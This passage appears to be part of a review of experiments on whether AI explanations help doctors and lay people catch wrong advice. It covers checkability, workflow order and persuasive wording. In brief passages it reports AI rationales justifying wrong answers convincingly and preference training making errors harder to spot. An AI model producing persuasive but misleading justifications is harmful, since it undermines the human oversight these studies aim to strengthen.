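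The rationales' one clear benefit for doctors was to make their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Without AI, the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. With written rationales, the correlation was 0.49. The benefit remained when the AI was wrong, whereas rationales for wrong predictions made lay people's confidence a worse guide. The benefit for doctors could matter in practice even if a doctor's first diagnosis is no more accurate, because she can ask a dermatologist when she is unsure.

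Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a lay person may use the same explanation to form an opinion. This is a sensible account of the results, but the experiment recorded people's answers, not how they reached them.

The experiments ran in 2024, and language models have improved considerably since then. A current model might give doctors more useful reasons, but it might also justify wrong answers in ways that are harder for anyone to fault.

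### Seeing the advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the advice. Some recorded an answer before seeing it, while others saw it at once and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. The order made almost no difference to final accuracy for lay people (0.5 points, p = 0.65) or doctors (2 points, p = 0.57).

Seeing the AI's advice first may have affected how people used it. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, but this difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors. The largest increase among doctors was 19 percentage points, in the group given written rationales. This suggests that a rationale may influence even doctors if they read it before forming their own view, but the groups were small and the measure has the flaw described above.

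According to the abstract of the 2025 version, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The later, published abstract, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, has only the weaker claim that seeing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", which fits the evidence better. Workflow experiments test the order of advice more directly.

### Specialists

The clinicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment were not skin specialists, so the results do not show how a dermatologist would use an explanation. They had more in common with the emergency doctors who read X-rays in Gaube's study than with the radiologists.

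Dermatologists may benefit from explanations. *Dermatologist like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* compared an AI system that gave explanations with one that did not. The explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on diseased cases and accuracy on healthy cases, so a doctor cannot score well by calling every case harmless. The gain is small, but the comparison is the right one for judging explanations, because dermatologists received AI advice in both conditions and explanations in only one.

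However, specialist knowledge does not reliably protect doctors from wrong advice. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so the result may not apply exactly to real software, but the experiment was far larger than most in the field. An eye-tracking study in the same review suggests that doctors may not examine explanations closely enough to apply their expertise, since physicians looked at them no more closely when the advice was unsafe.

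### Radiologists and novices with head scans

In a crossover trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, 50 radiologists and 75 novices read head CT scans with AI advice that was right in 80% of cases. Their task was almost the same as the doctor's in the example. Each reader worked under more than one condition, so differences in skill between readers matter less than they would with a separate group for each display.

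Under-reliance reduced the readers' accuracy more than over-reliance did. This could have happened even if they were worse at spotting wrong advice than at accepting right advice. Suppose a reader sees 100 scans and follows half of the 20 wrong recommendations but rejects only 15% of the 80 right ones. She makes 10 errors through over-reliance and 12 through under-reliance. She is much more likely to make an error when the advice is wrong, but right advice is four times as common. An explanation could therefore raise her accuracy just by making her accept more advice, even if she caught fewer of the software's mistakes.

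The trial's odds ratio of 1.84 compares correct advice with an annotation to no AI at all, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. For a reader who would be right 70% of the time alone, it would mean being right about 81% of the time. Much of that improvement could come from being told the right answer. If correct advice without an annotation had an odds ratio of 1.6, for example, adding the annotation would multiply the odds of a correct answer by only 1.15, raising the reader's accuracy from about 79% to 81%.

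The ratio also covers only cases where the advice was correct. An annotation that made readers more willing to accept any advice would do very well on these cases, and its harm would appear only on the 20% of scans where the advice was wrong.

### Why the trials disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted how patients with lung cancer would respond to treatment, first alone and then with an AI model and SHAP explanations. Their sensitivity rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and both lung cancer specialists and other physicians improved. But none of the physicians saw the model's predictions without explanations, so the whole improvement might have come from the predictions alone.

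Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons assessed brain scans. The surgeons were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% accurate with AI predictions, and 88.5% accurate when heat-map explanations were added. The explanations accounted for only 0.8 points of the 6-point gain, and that part was not significant. Comparing only the first and last figures would therefore overstate the benefit of explanations.

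The kind of explanation matters too. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* found that a recommended insulin dose alone did little to improve clinicians' accuracy, but adding a reasonable explanation improved it significantly. The researchers suggest that doctors may be unwilling to follow a "black-box" tool. Here explanations may have helped by overcoming under-reliance, the opposite of the problem Xu's lay people had. In a general review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 38 of the 53 studies that dealt with explanations or uncertainty reported benefits, but 22 found that the format mattered, and some formats added mental effort or encouraged over-reliance.

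The effect of expertise is hard to isolate because the groups' tasks also differed. In Xu's study, lay people chose between two answers, while doctors could choose among hundreds. The studies also use "expert" loosely. On average, written rationales came with the largest gain for lay people and the smallest for primary care doctors, while a different kind of explanation helped dermatologists. These results show no steady trend from novice to specialist. In the gestational age study, even clinicians in the same profession responded in opposite ways.

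Changing only the share of wrong advice can reverse a trial's result. In Xu and colleagues' first experiment, lay people who saw a written rationale gained 4.8 points more in accuracy than those who saw only the prediction when the AI was right, and lost 6.5 points more when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at every level of AI accuracy, the rationale would add 4.8 points in a trial with only correct advice and about 2.9 points at the experiment's 83% AI accuracy. It would lower accuracy by about 0.9 points in a trial where half the advice was wrong. The gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were right about 58% of the time.

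Most medical software is more accurate than that, so on average a persuasive explanation could help a lay person who has nobody else to ask. If hospital doctors responded the same way, it would weaken human oversight.

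## Situational trust: the task and whether explanations can be checked

A persuasive explanation is most dangerous when the user cannot quickly check whether the advice is right. Whether they can depends on the task as well as on their expertise. An explanation is checkable if it lets the user test the advice with less effort than it would take to solve the task alone.

A maze is a clear example of a task where an explanation makes an answer easy to check. Suppose software identifies the north exit as the way out of a large maze. Finding a route by hand could take ten minutes, but if the software draws its route, a person can check in a few seconds whether the line crosses a wall.

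A logic proof works in much the same way. Suppose four patients need scans, Adams must go before Brown, Brown must go before Clark, and Diaz can't go last. The software puts Clark last, with the explanation that Adams and Brown must each go before someone else and Diaz can't go last. A reader can check each step against the rules without trying all 24 possible orders.

A heat map on a head scan is less helpful, because the doctor still has to decide whether the highlighted patch is blood. The map makes the advice much easier to check if her difficulty is finding a thin bleed among dozens of slices, but it hardly helps if she has trouble telling a vein from a bleed.

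### Matching the AI to the human

Interest in checkability grew out of disappointing results. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that experiments seeming to favour explanations had used an AI much more accurate than the participants. In one experiment on fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Explanations could have raised accuracy there just by making people defer to the AI more often.

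The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 people they recruited judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions of the kind used in law-school admission tests. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted text for the reviews and a short rationale written by a human expert for the logic questions.

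Working with the AI made people more accurate. On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate, but people who saw the AI's advice and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores on any task. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

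Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to most people, who may then have learned to rely on it less.

### The argument from verification

Two members of that team later proposed a reason for such results in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023). They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. Someone who sees only a recommendation has to accept it on faith or solve the problem herself. If an explanation lets her verify it easily, she can accept the advice that passes and focus her effort on the cases where it fails.

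This would make even an inaccurate AI useful. In one of their examples, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but she can always tell when it is right. Her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. If an explanation merely persuaded her to always follow this AI, her accuracy would fall to 10%.

Most explanations in published experiments describe how the model reached its answer, and Fok and Weld see two reasons why this rarely helps. The AI may be wrong for a credible reason, as when it flags a scan for bleeding and its heat map highlights a vein that looks just like a bleed. It may also be right for a bad reason, as when the map highlights a metal clip but the patient has a bleed elsewhere. In that second case, a doctor who dismisses the flag because of the clip makes a mistake, and one who doesn't dismiss it has to read the whole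 scan anyway, so the map saves her no time.

The same kind of explanation can be checkable in one task and not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to verify where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise from the opening of a film review isn't enough to verify that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Whether an explanation can be checked also depends on the exact question. A drawn route proves that a maze has a way out, but not that this exit is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest route to each of the three exits would help people check which is nearest, while showing only the recommended route would not.

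Checking an explanation can also show that it is wrong without showing that the answer is wrong. If an explanation gives a route through a maze that crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but another route to the same exit may exist. Likewise, a faulty proof can have a true conclusion. For some questions, no explanation can let a person fully check the answer, because the answer depends on things that neither the person nor the AI can see. For example, of two people with identical loan applications, one may repay while the other defaults.

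Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such advantage, and in three the advantage also appeared without explanations. Knowing the results may have influenced these judgments, since Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public and had no separate measure of how easy verification was.

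Older research on human groups independently supports their idea. Laughlin and Ellis found that a group can solve a mathematical puzzle if only one member has the answer, provided that member can demonstrate it to the others. This doesn't hold for matters of taste or judgement. The other members also need to know enough to recognise a correct solution, so whether people can check an explanation depends on their expertise as well as on the explanation.

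### The cost of checking

People may not check an explanation even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat over-reliance as the result of a sometimes unconscious choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right.

Suppose, for example, that an AI is right 80% of the time, checking always leads to the right answer, and each right answer earns 50 cents. Checking then raises the chance of being right by 20 percentage points, which is worth 10 cents. If a right answer earns only 1 cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother. Checking is also worth less as the AI improves. If the AI is right 98% of the time, checking is worth only 1 cent even with the 50-cent reward.

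Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with 731 people in five studies. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. When the AI was wrong, the route in its explanation went through a wall.

In the first study, a highlighted route reduced over-reliance on the AI in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. In a small maze, following the AI's route is about as much work as finding one's own, so the explanation saves little effort.

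The second study gave other participants the same route in words ("left, up, right" and so on). They over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. This is probably the best evidence that over-reliance depends on the effort of checking, because the two explanations contained the same information and differed mainly in how hard they were to check.

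Next, the researchers made the AI's errors obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed wrong advice, but each saw only about three wrong recommendations, so the true rate of over-reliance could still be several per cent. In the fourth study, people over-relied less when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

The last study measured how much people valued explanations by letting them choose between earning 100 credits for a maze without an explanation and earning fewer for a maze with one. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

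These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but under unusually favourable conditions. Anyone who looked could see every error, whereas nothing on a brain scan marks a mistake as plainly as a wall in a maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of trust by not telling participants how accurate the AI was and giving no feedback on answers during the main task. But a doctor who has seen the software succeed all week might not check its explanation at all.

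### Puzzles and logic questions

The cost account predicts that an explanation in words will work better on a verbal task than on a visual one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026, revised August) reports three studies of university students that bear on this prediction.

The visual task used puzzles that showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing, which the solver picked from eight options. In the first study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could revise their own answer after each. The explanation was either a heat map or a rationale written by a language model.

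| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| **Confidence (1 to 5)** | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate but did not raise their confidence. The explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy. When the AI was wrong and the student had first disagreed with it, students were right about 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the explanation.

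In the second study, 100 students, split into five groups of 20, each attempted ten puzzles. The AI was right on six. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time, while the four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among those four. So the AI's answer helped a great deal, but adding a rationale, a heat map or probabilities for each option did not clearly improve scores further.

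The error recovery rate was 16.2% with language-model rationales and 37.5% with probabilities. Each group made only 80 decisions on wrong advice, so these rates correspond to 13 and 30 recoveries, and a test across all four AI groups narrowly missed significance (p = .055). The rationales and probabilities also came from different models, and the researchers selected puzzles separately for each group so that the AI gave six right answers and four wrong ones. The mistakes may therefore have been easier to spot in one group.

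The rationales did much better in the third study, which used law-school logic questions, again with 20 students per group and an AI that was right on six out of ten questions.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Error recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language-model rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
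| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students shown a language model's rationale along with its answer were 24 percentage points more accurate than those shown only the answer. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right advice and 8 from correcting more of the AI's errors. Unlike most explanations in this field, the rationales were associated with improvements on both right and wrong advice. Students with rationales were also more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether they did better than students working alone.

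The gain in accuracy is clearly significant. The evidence on error recovery is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. Even with rationales, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit logic questions because the questions are also verbal. On a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn a sentence about shapes back into a picture before checking it, much like the people who had to trace written directions through a maze.

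The two tasks differed in more than format. ChatGPT-5, a newer model, wrote the rationales for the logic task, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the puzzles. For some puzzles, the researchers had to tell Claude how many shapes there were because it had trouble counting them. They also asked Claude to explain its best choice, but asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option. Students doing the logic task could therefore compare the AI's case for its answer with its comments on the others, which resembles seeing the routes to all three exits. This may explain the result as well as the verbal format does.

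### Persuasive wording

Some questions are too uncertain for any rationale to settle. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether a school student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a short table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. For each task, one group of 40 people saw no explanation, and three other groups of 40 saw a narrative explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language, respectively.

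The narratives made no significant difference to accuracy (p = .44), but they affected how often people followed the AI (p = .03). Reliance rose on both right and wrong predictions. In an exploratory analysis, it rose at least as much on the wrong ones, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve.

Only the neutral narrative raised reliance significantly above the level for predictions alone. With the extremely persuasive narrative, reliance was somewhat lower than with the neutral one and people took longer to decide. The exaggerated language may have made them wary. Removing persuasive language from an explanation would therefore not necessarily make it safe, because a plain account of a student's study hours and absences can sound like a good reason without showing whether she passed.

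Better language models may not solve this problem. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for how well a written justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They sort cases into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader would judge it correctly without the justification. The score is the share of correct judgements readers make with the justification, averaged across the four groups. A reader who accepts every answer gets 50%, even if the model is right 90% of the time.

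On mathematical and factual questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder for readers to recognise. In one case, training a model on human preferences had a similar effect, reducing the share of correct judgements on a hard-to-spot type of wrong answer from 72% to 60%. Adding outside information, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts, helped, but rewriting justifications in a different style didn't.

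Most of the readers in this work were language models. In the one test with people, 19 students judged mathematical answers correctly 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. The findings about better models still need testing on people, but they are a reason not to expect explanations to become easier to check just because models become more accurate.

### Evidence instead of argument

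An explanation can also point the user to evidence outside the model. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a written argument. Participants checked details, such as a study's location, that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the AI's answer, and a third read a language model's explanation of the answer.

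Passages and explanations both saved time. People with passages judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with explanations accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, which put the explanations at a disadvantage. However, a system that has already given an answer may similarly justify it even when it is wrong. The passages worked best on simple details, and the full article may be safer for more complex answers.

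Other recent work also supports showing people evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let people see the analysis behind a chatbot's claims about data. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate. For incorrect claims, citations also worked better than showing the computer code, which offered a way to check the claim too but was probably harder to read. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while citing sources was associated with less over-reliance.

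People can also use evidence to check an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, and participants often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations.

### Two opposed routes

An explanation may both invite and discourage scrutiny. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*). They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone had AI advice, and about half also saw SHAP explanations of how much each feature of the car had contributed to that advice. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time.

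They counted harmful switches, where a person gave up a correct first answer for wrong advice, and helpful switches, where a person corrected a wrong first answer. Participants then rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how far they held it responsible for the outcome.

People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. In the researchers' statistical model, perceived transparency then affected harmful switches in three ways:

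- **Scrutiny:** people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches, other things being equal (−0.255).
- **Trust in competence:** they also thought the AI more competent (0.796), and people who thought so made more harmful switches (0.265). Multiplying the two gives +0.211.
- **Responsibility:** they held the AI more responsible (0.664), which also went with more harmful switches (0.327). The product is +0.217.

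The total is −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217, or +0.173. On this account, an explanation prompts people to examine the advice, but it also makes the AI seem competent and accountable, and these two effects together outweigh the first. This would help explain why experiments on explanations often find little overall change.

The account is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The researchers randomly assigned explanations but only measured perceptions of transparency, competence and responsibility, so people may have rated the AI as competent and transparent because they had already decided to follow it. The evidence for the scrutiny effect is especially weak. In the raw data, people who found the AI more transparent made harmful switches slightly more often. The relationship turned negative only after the researchers adjusted for two closely related ratings, and even then it was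 only just significant (p = .045).

In the direct comparison, seeing explanations correlated only weakly with making harmful switches (0.105), which could easily be chance with 200 people. People averaged about one harmful switch each, and more than half made none. Perceived transparency was associated with more helpful switches about as strongly as with more harmful ones (0.174). The results fit a general increase in following advice at least as well as a particular tendency to follow wrong advice.

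A SHAP list also gives people little to check. It might show that the AI gave a car's mileage too much weight, but someone who doesn't know what the car is worth can't easily recognize the error. Matschak and colleagues didn't test whether the balance between the two routes would change if people could verify the price.

### How far checkability explains the results

Many of these findings fit the idea that explanations help more when people can check them. Explanations reduced over-reliance when people could check them by following a line through a maze, and passages from the original text helped people more than an argument about it. When people could not verify predictions, such as those about a student's results or a stranger's income, narrative explanations increased reliance without improving accuracy.

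The results for logic questions are harder to fit to this theory. Fok and Weld classed the expert rationales in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as not allowing verification, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that they were too complicated. Yet language-model rationales for the same kind of question later produced the largest gain in Cohen and colleagues' studies. The newer rationales may have been checkable because they discussed every option, but if researchers call an explanation checkable only after it has worked, no result could count against the theory.

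People may also catch errors when they can't check the explanation. On the visual puzzles, the recovery rate was highest when people saw probabilities, which can help them judge when to be suspicious but not what is wrong. On book reviews, people resisted wrong advice better with highlighted words, which Fok and Weld consider uncheckable. Neither result is strong, but both suggest that a warning or an obvious blunder can sometimes substitute for a check.

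An explanation that people can't check can still raise accuracy by reducing under-reliance, as may have happened with the insulin doses. The theory is more convincing as an account of how people catch mistakes, which is mostly what human oversight requires.

People can also easily confuse checking a reason with checking the advice. The lay people who read about the asymmetrical mole could confirm the asymmetry in the photograph, but not the diagnosis. That rationale was not checkable under the definition used here, although it may well have felt checkable to them.

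A fair test would measure checkability before measuring its effects. One group could solve the cases alone while another used the explanation to judge whether the AI's advice was right. Half of the advice would be wrong. If the second group was faster and at least as accurate, the explanation would count as checkable. New participants would then do the ordinary task with or without the explanation. The theory would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if checkable explanations failed to reduce over-reliance among people who had the time and a reason to check, or if uncheckable explanations reduced it just as much.

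If the theory is right, an arrow on a head scan should help a radiologist reject a false alarm but not catch a bleed that the software missed, since a scan without a flag has no arrow to check.

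## Situational trust: workflow, time and workplace

A doctor who sees the software's flag as she opens a head scan may respond to its explanation differently from an equally skilled doctor who sees the same heat map after deciding that the scan is clear. Whether a doctor has formed her own opinion before she sees the heat map depends on how the hospital arranges the work.

### What the order could change

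In a one-step workflow, the main danger is anchoring. Suppose the scan opens with a flag and a heat map over a crescent on the left side of the brain. The doctor first checks whether the crescent could be blood, and she may never look properly at the other side. A flag alone would have sent her searching through the whole scan, so here the explanation makes the anchoring worse.

In a two-step workflow, a radiologist can compare the heat map with her own reading, but she has already made a decision and may want to defend it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, note that people find it hard to reverse a decision, partly because of the effort they have put into it and partly because they favour evidence that confirms what they think. They cite work by Kirkebøen and colleagues in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though reversals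 improved the results.

Reading an explanation also takes effort. In the two-step workflow, the doctor has already finished with the case and has to reopen it, which Fogliato and colleagues compare to resuming a task after an interruption. She has little reason to read the explanation if the flag agrees with her, but she may study it if the flag contradicts her. It therefore isn't obvious in advance whether it is safer for her to judge the case before or after seeing the flag.

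### Making people think first

Doctors used cognitive forcing to slow down hasty diagnoses long before they had AI advice. Examples include checklists, a pause before the final diagnosis and a rule that the doctor must explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely evaluate each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. If so, a better explanation won't help much unless something makes people think about it.

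In one experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four substitutes, with the estimated carbohydrate saving and similarity in flavour for each. Some people saw this information immediately, and one version added a warning when the AI was unsure. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first, as in a two-step workflow. One group had no AI.

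As a group, the three forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and explanation at once. People still followed some wrong advice on meals they would have judged better on their own. They over-relied less with the designs they found harder, liked less and trusted less, so a company that chose its design by user ratings would have picked one that was worse at reducing over-reliance. The forcing designs helped people with a high need for cognition more than others.

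Everyone in this experiment who had the AI's help also had an explanation. The results therefore show that forcing people to think can improve on an explanation alone, but they do not show whether an explanation is more useful in two steps than in one.

### Veterinary radiologists

Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to examine X-rays of 40 dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings were present. The radiologists had help from an AI model that the company was considering for use. It gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those that scored at least 60%, without giving reasons. Some radiologists saw its output together with the X-ray, and the rest saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis.

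Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often than those who saw the advice first, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely revised their answers. They also rated the AI as less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. This is a drawback because a second reader might have settled the disagreement. The two workflows took about the same time.

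Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once agreed with it more. Although the AI was more accurate than they were, they gained only marginally because they accepted its mistakes too. Whether they saw its output at once or later hardly mattered for critical or life-threatening findings. A bleed inside the skull is critical, so a doctor reading head scans may be less prone to anchoring than the average result suggests.

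Only nineteen people were divided between the two workflows, so a few radiologists who were unusually reluctant to change their answers could have affected the comparison. The form also started with every finding set to "no", and only 7% of the findings were present. The default answer was therefore usually right, and a radiologist who had overlooked a finding had to go back and change it. This may have made revisions rarer than with a single yes-or-no question about a bleed.

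### Two workflows, with and without explanations

Spillner and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of whether order changes an explanation's effect, because it varied both the workflow and the explanation. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the 298 who finished. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 students, they saw grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debts, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out.

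The researchers set the AI's answers in advance so that 11 of the 15 (73%) were right, because even simple real models were over 95% accurate on these data. The explanation highlighted the three facts about the student that best fitted the AI's answer. Participants didn't learn how many of their decisions were right until the end. The table shows the average trust they reported, on a scale from 1 to 5.

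| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **One step** | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| **Two steps** | 3.20 | 3.34 |

Explanations were associated with slightly higher trust in the two-step workflow and slightly lower trust in the one-step workflow. Judging by the spread of the scores, neither difference would be significant on its own. There is stronger evidence that the workflow changed the effect of explanations (p < 0.01, after adjusting for people's knowledge of the subject and experience with AI). Researchers who tested only one workflow would probably have found no effect on trust, and might have concluded that explanations don't matter.

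People who said they knew the subject reported more trust when the workflow had two steps, while those with little knowledge reported more when it had one. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who could assess a student's record themselves found the AI more trustworthy because it confirmed their reasoning. An explanation may have a similar effect. If someone has already noticed a student's failed exams and the AI then highlights them, its reasoning seems to match hers. Someone who sees the highlighting from the start doesn't experience that agreement.

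The two-step workflow also increased over-reliance (p = 0.001), with or without explanations. Overall, participants agreed with the AI 73% of the time and were right 73% of the time, so they must have followed about half of the wrong recommendations and 82% of the right ones. The reported effect multiplies the odds of following wrong advice by about 1.6, so over-reliance was probably around 45% in the one-step workflow and 55% in the two-step workflow. Each person saw four wrong recommendations, so the two-step workflow led to roughly one more accepted error for every two or three people.

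Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance in either workflow. In the same experiment, reported trust and reliance had a correlation of only 0.25. People who knew little about the subject, for instance, said they trusted the AI less but relied on it just as much.

### Why the experiments disagree

Participants in Buçinca's and Fogliato's experiments followed wrong advice less often when they had to answer before seeing it, but Spillner's participants followed it more often. Explanations can't easily account for this difference. Answering first reduced over-reliance both in Buçinca's experiment, which included explanations, and in Fogliato's, which did not. In Spillner's experiment, it increased over-reliance with or without explanations.

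The participants' confidence in their own answers may explain part of the conflict. A radiologist who has diagnosed a dog's enlarged heart can draw on years of training. Spillner's participants were right 67% of the time before they saw the advice, had only an imagined job at stake and received no feedback, so they had much less reason to keep their first answer.

The benefit of more thinking may also depend on whether people can check the advice. Buçinca's participants could compare the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph, and a pause gave them time to notice that the rice was really cauliflower. Nobody can see from a table of grades whether a student will drop out, so more time to think would not help people check that prediction.

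Spillner and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. This fits poorly with their earlier analysis of two-step decisions, in which people who took longer over a first answer were less likely to abandon it. Alternatively, people in the one-step group may often have decided from the student's record and barely glanced at the advice, while people in the two-step group would easily have noticed when the advice contradicted their first answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

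They also suggest that two-step workflows improved performance in earlier studies, including Fogliato's, by making people agree more with an AI that was better than they were. But Fogliato's radiologists agreed with the AI less in the two-step workflow, and the marginal gain in accuracy came with the one-step workflow.

Chance may also have affected the result. All of Spillner's participants saw the same four wrong recommendations, and a different four might have produced a different result. The simulated explanations always supported the AI's answer, so they could never reveal a weakness in its reasoning.

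For a hospital, the veterinary study is probably the better guide, because its participants were experts doing a familiar task with a real model. However, participants who recorded a first answer agreed less often with right advice as well as wrong advice, and Xu and colleagues found that order made almost no difference to doctors' final accuracy. Recording a first answer has therefore not been shown to protect reliably against over-reliance.

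Spillner and colleagues recommend using two steps mainly for research and one step in everyday applications. One online experiment is too little evidence for that recommendation. Their proposal to ask for a first answer only when the AI has low confidence seems more promising because it would save time on routine cases, but they did not test it.

### How little people read

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 people who did the student task in two steps, with highlighted facts, a bar chart, a written text or no explanation. The researchers had expected participants to read the explanations. Judging by the group sizes, about half of the participants were probably also in the 2026 experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

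In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation before making their final decision. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it.

This doesn't mean they were careless about the task. People who decided in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds, presumably because harder cases took longer. The hidden instruction also came with the easiest case, on which the AI agreed with everyone's first answer.

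Participants seem to have skipped the explanations mainly because the AI agreed with them. When the AI agreed with a participant's first answer, the final decision took about half as long as when it disagreed. This leaves a serious gap in human oversight. If a doctor and the software both mistake a vein for a bleed, the doctor has no reason to examine the heat map, even if it would have revealed the error.

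When the AI disagreed, people changed their answer 43% of the time. They switched in 48% of cases where the AI was right and 34% where it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. The table shows how often they switched when given a written text, depending on whether they had used AI before.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **No experience with AI** | 76.7% | 73.3% |
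| **Experience with AI** | 51.1% | 36.9% |

Wrong text explanations persuaded people without experience almost as often as right ones. People with experience were harder to persuade and somewhat better at telling right explanations from wrong ones. Bar charts did worse with the experienced group, who switched to wrong answers 59% of the time and to right ones 53% of the time.

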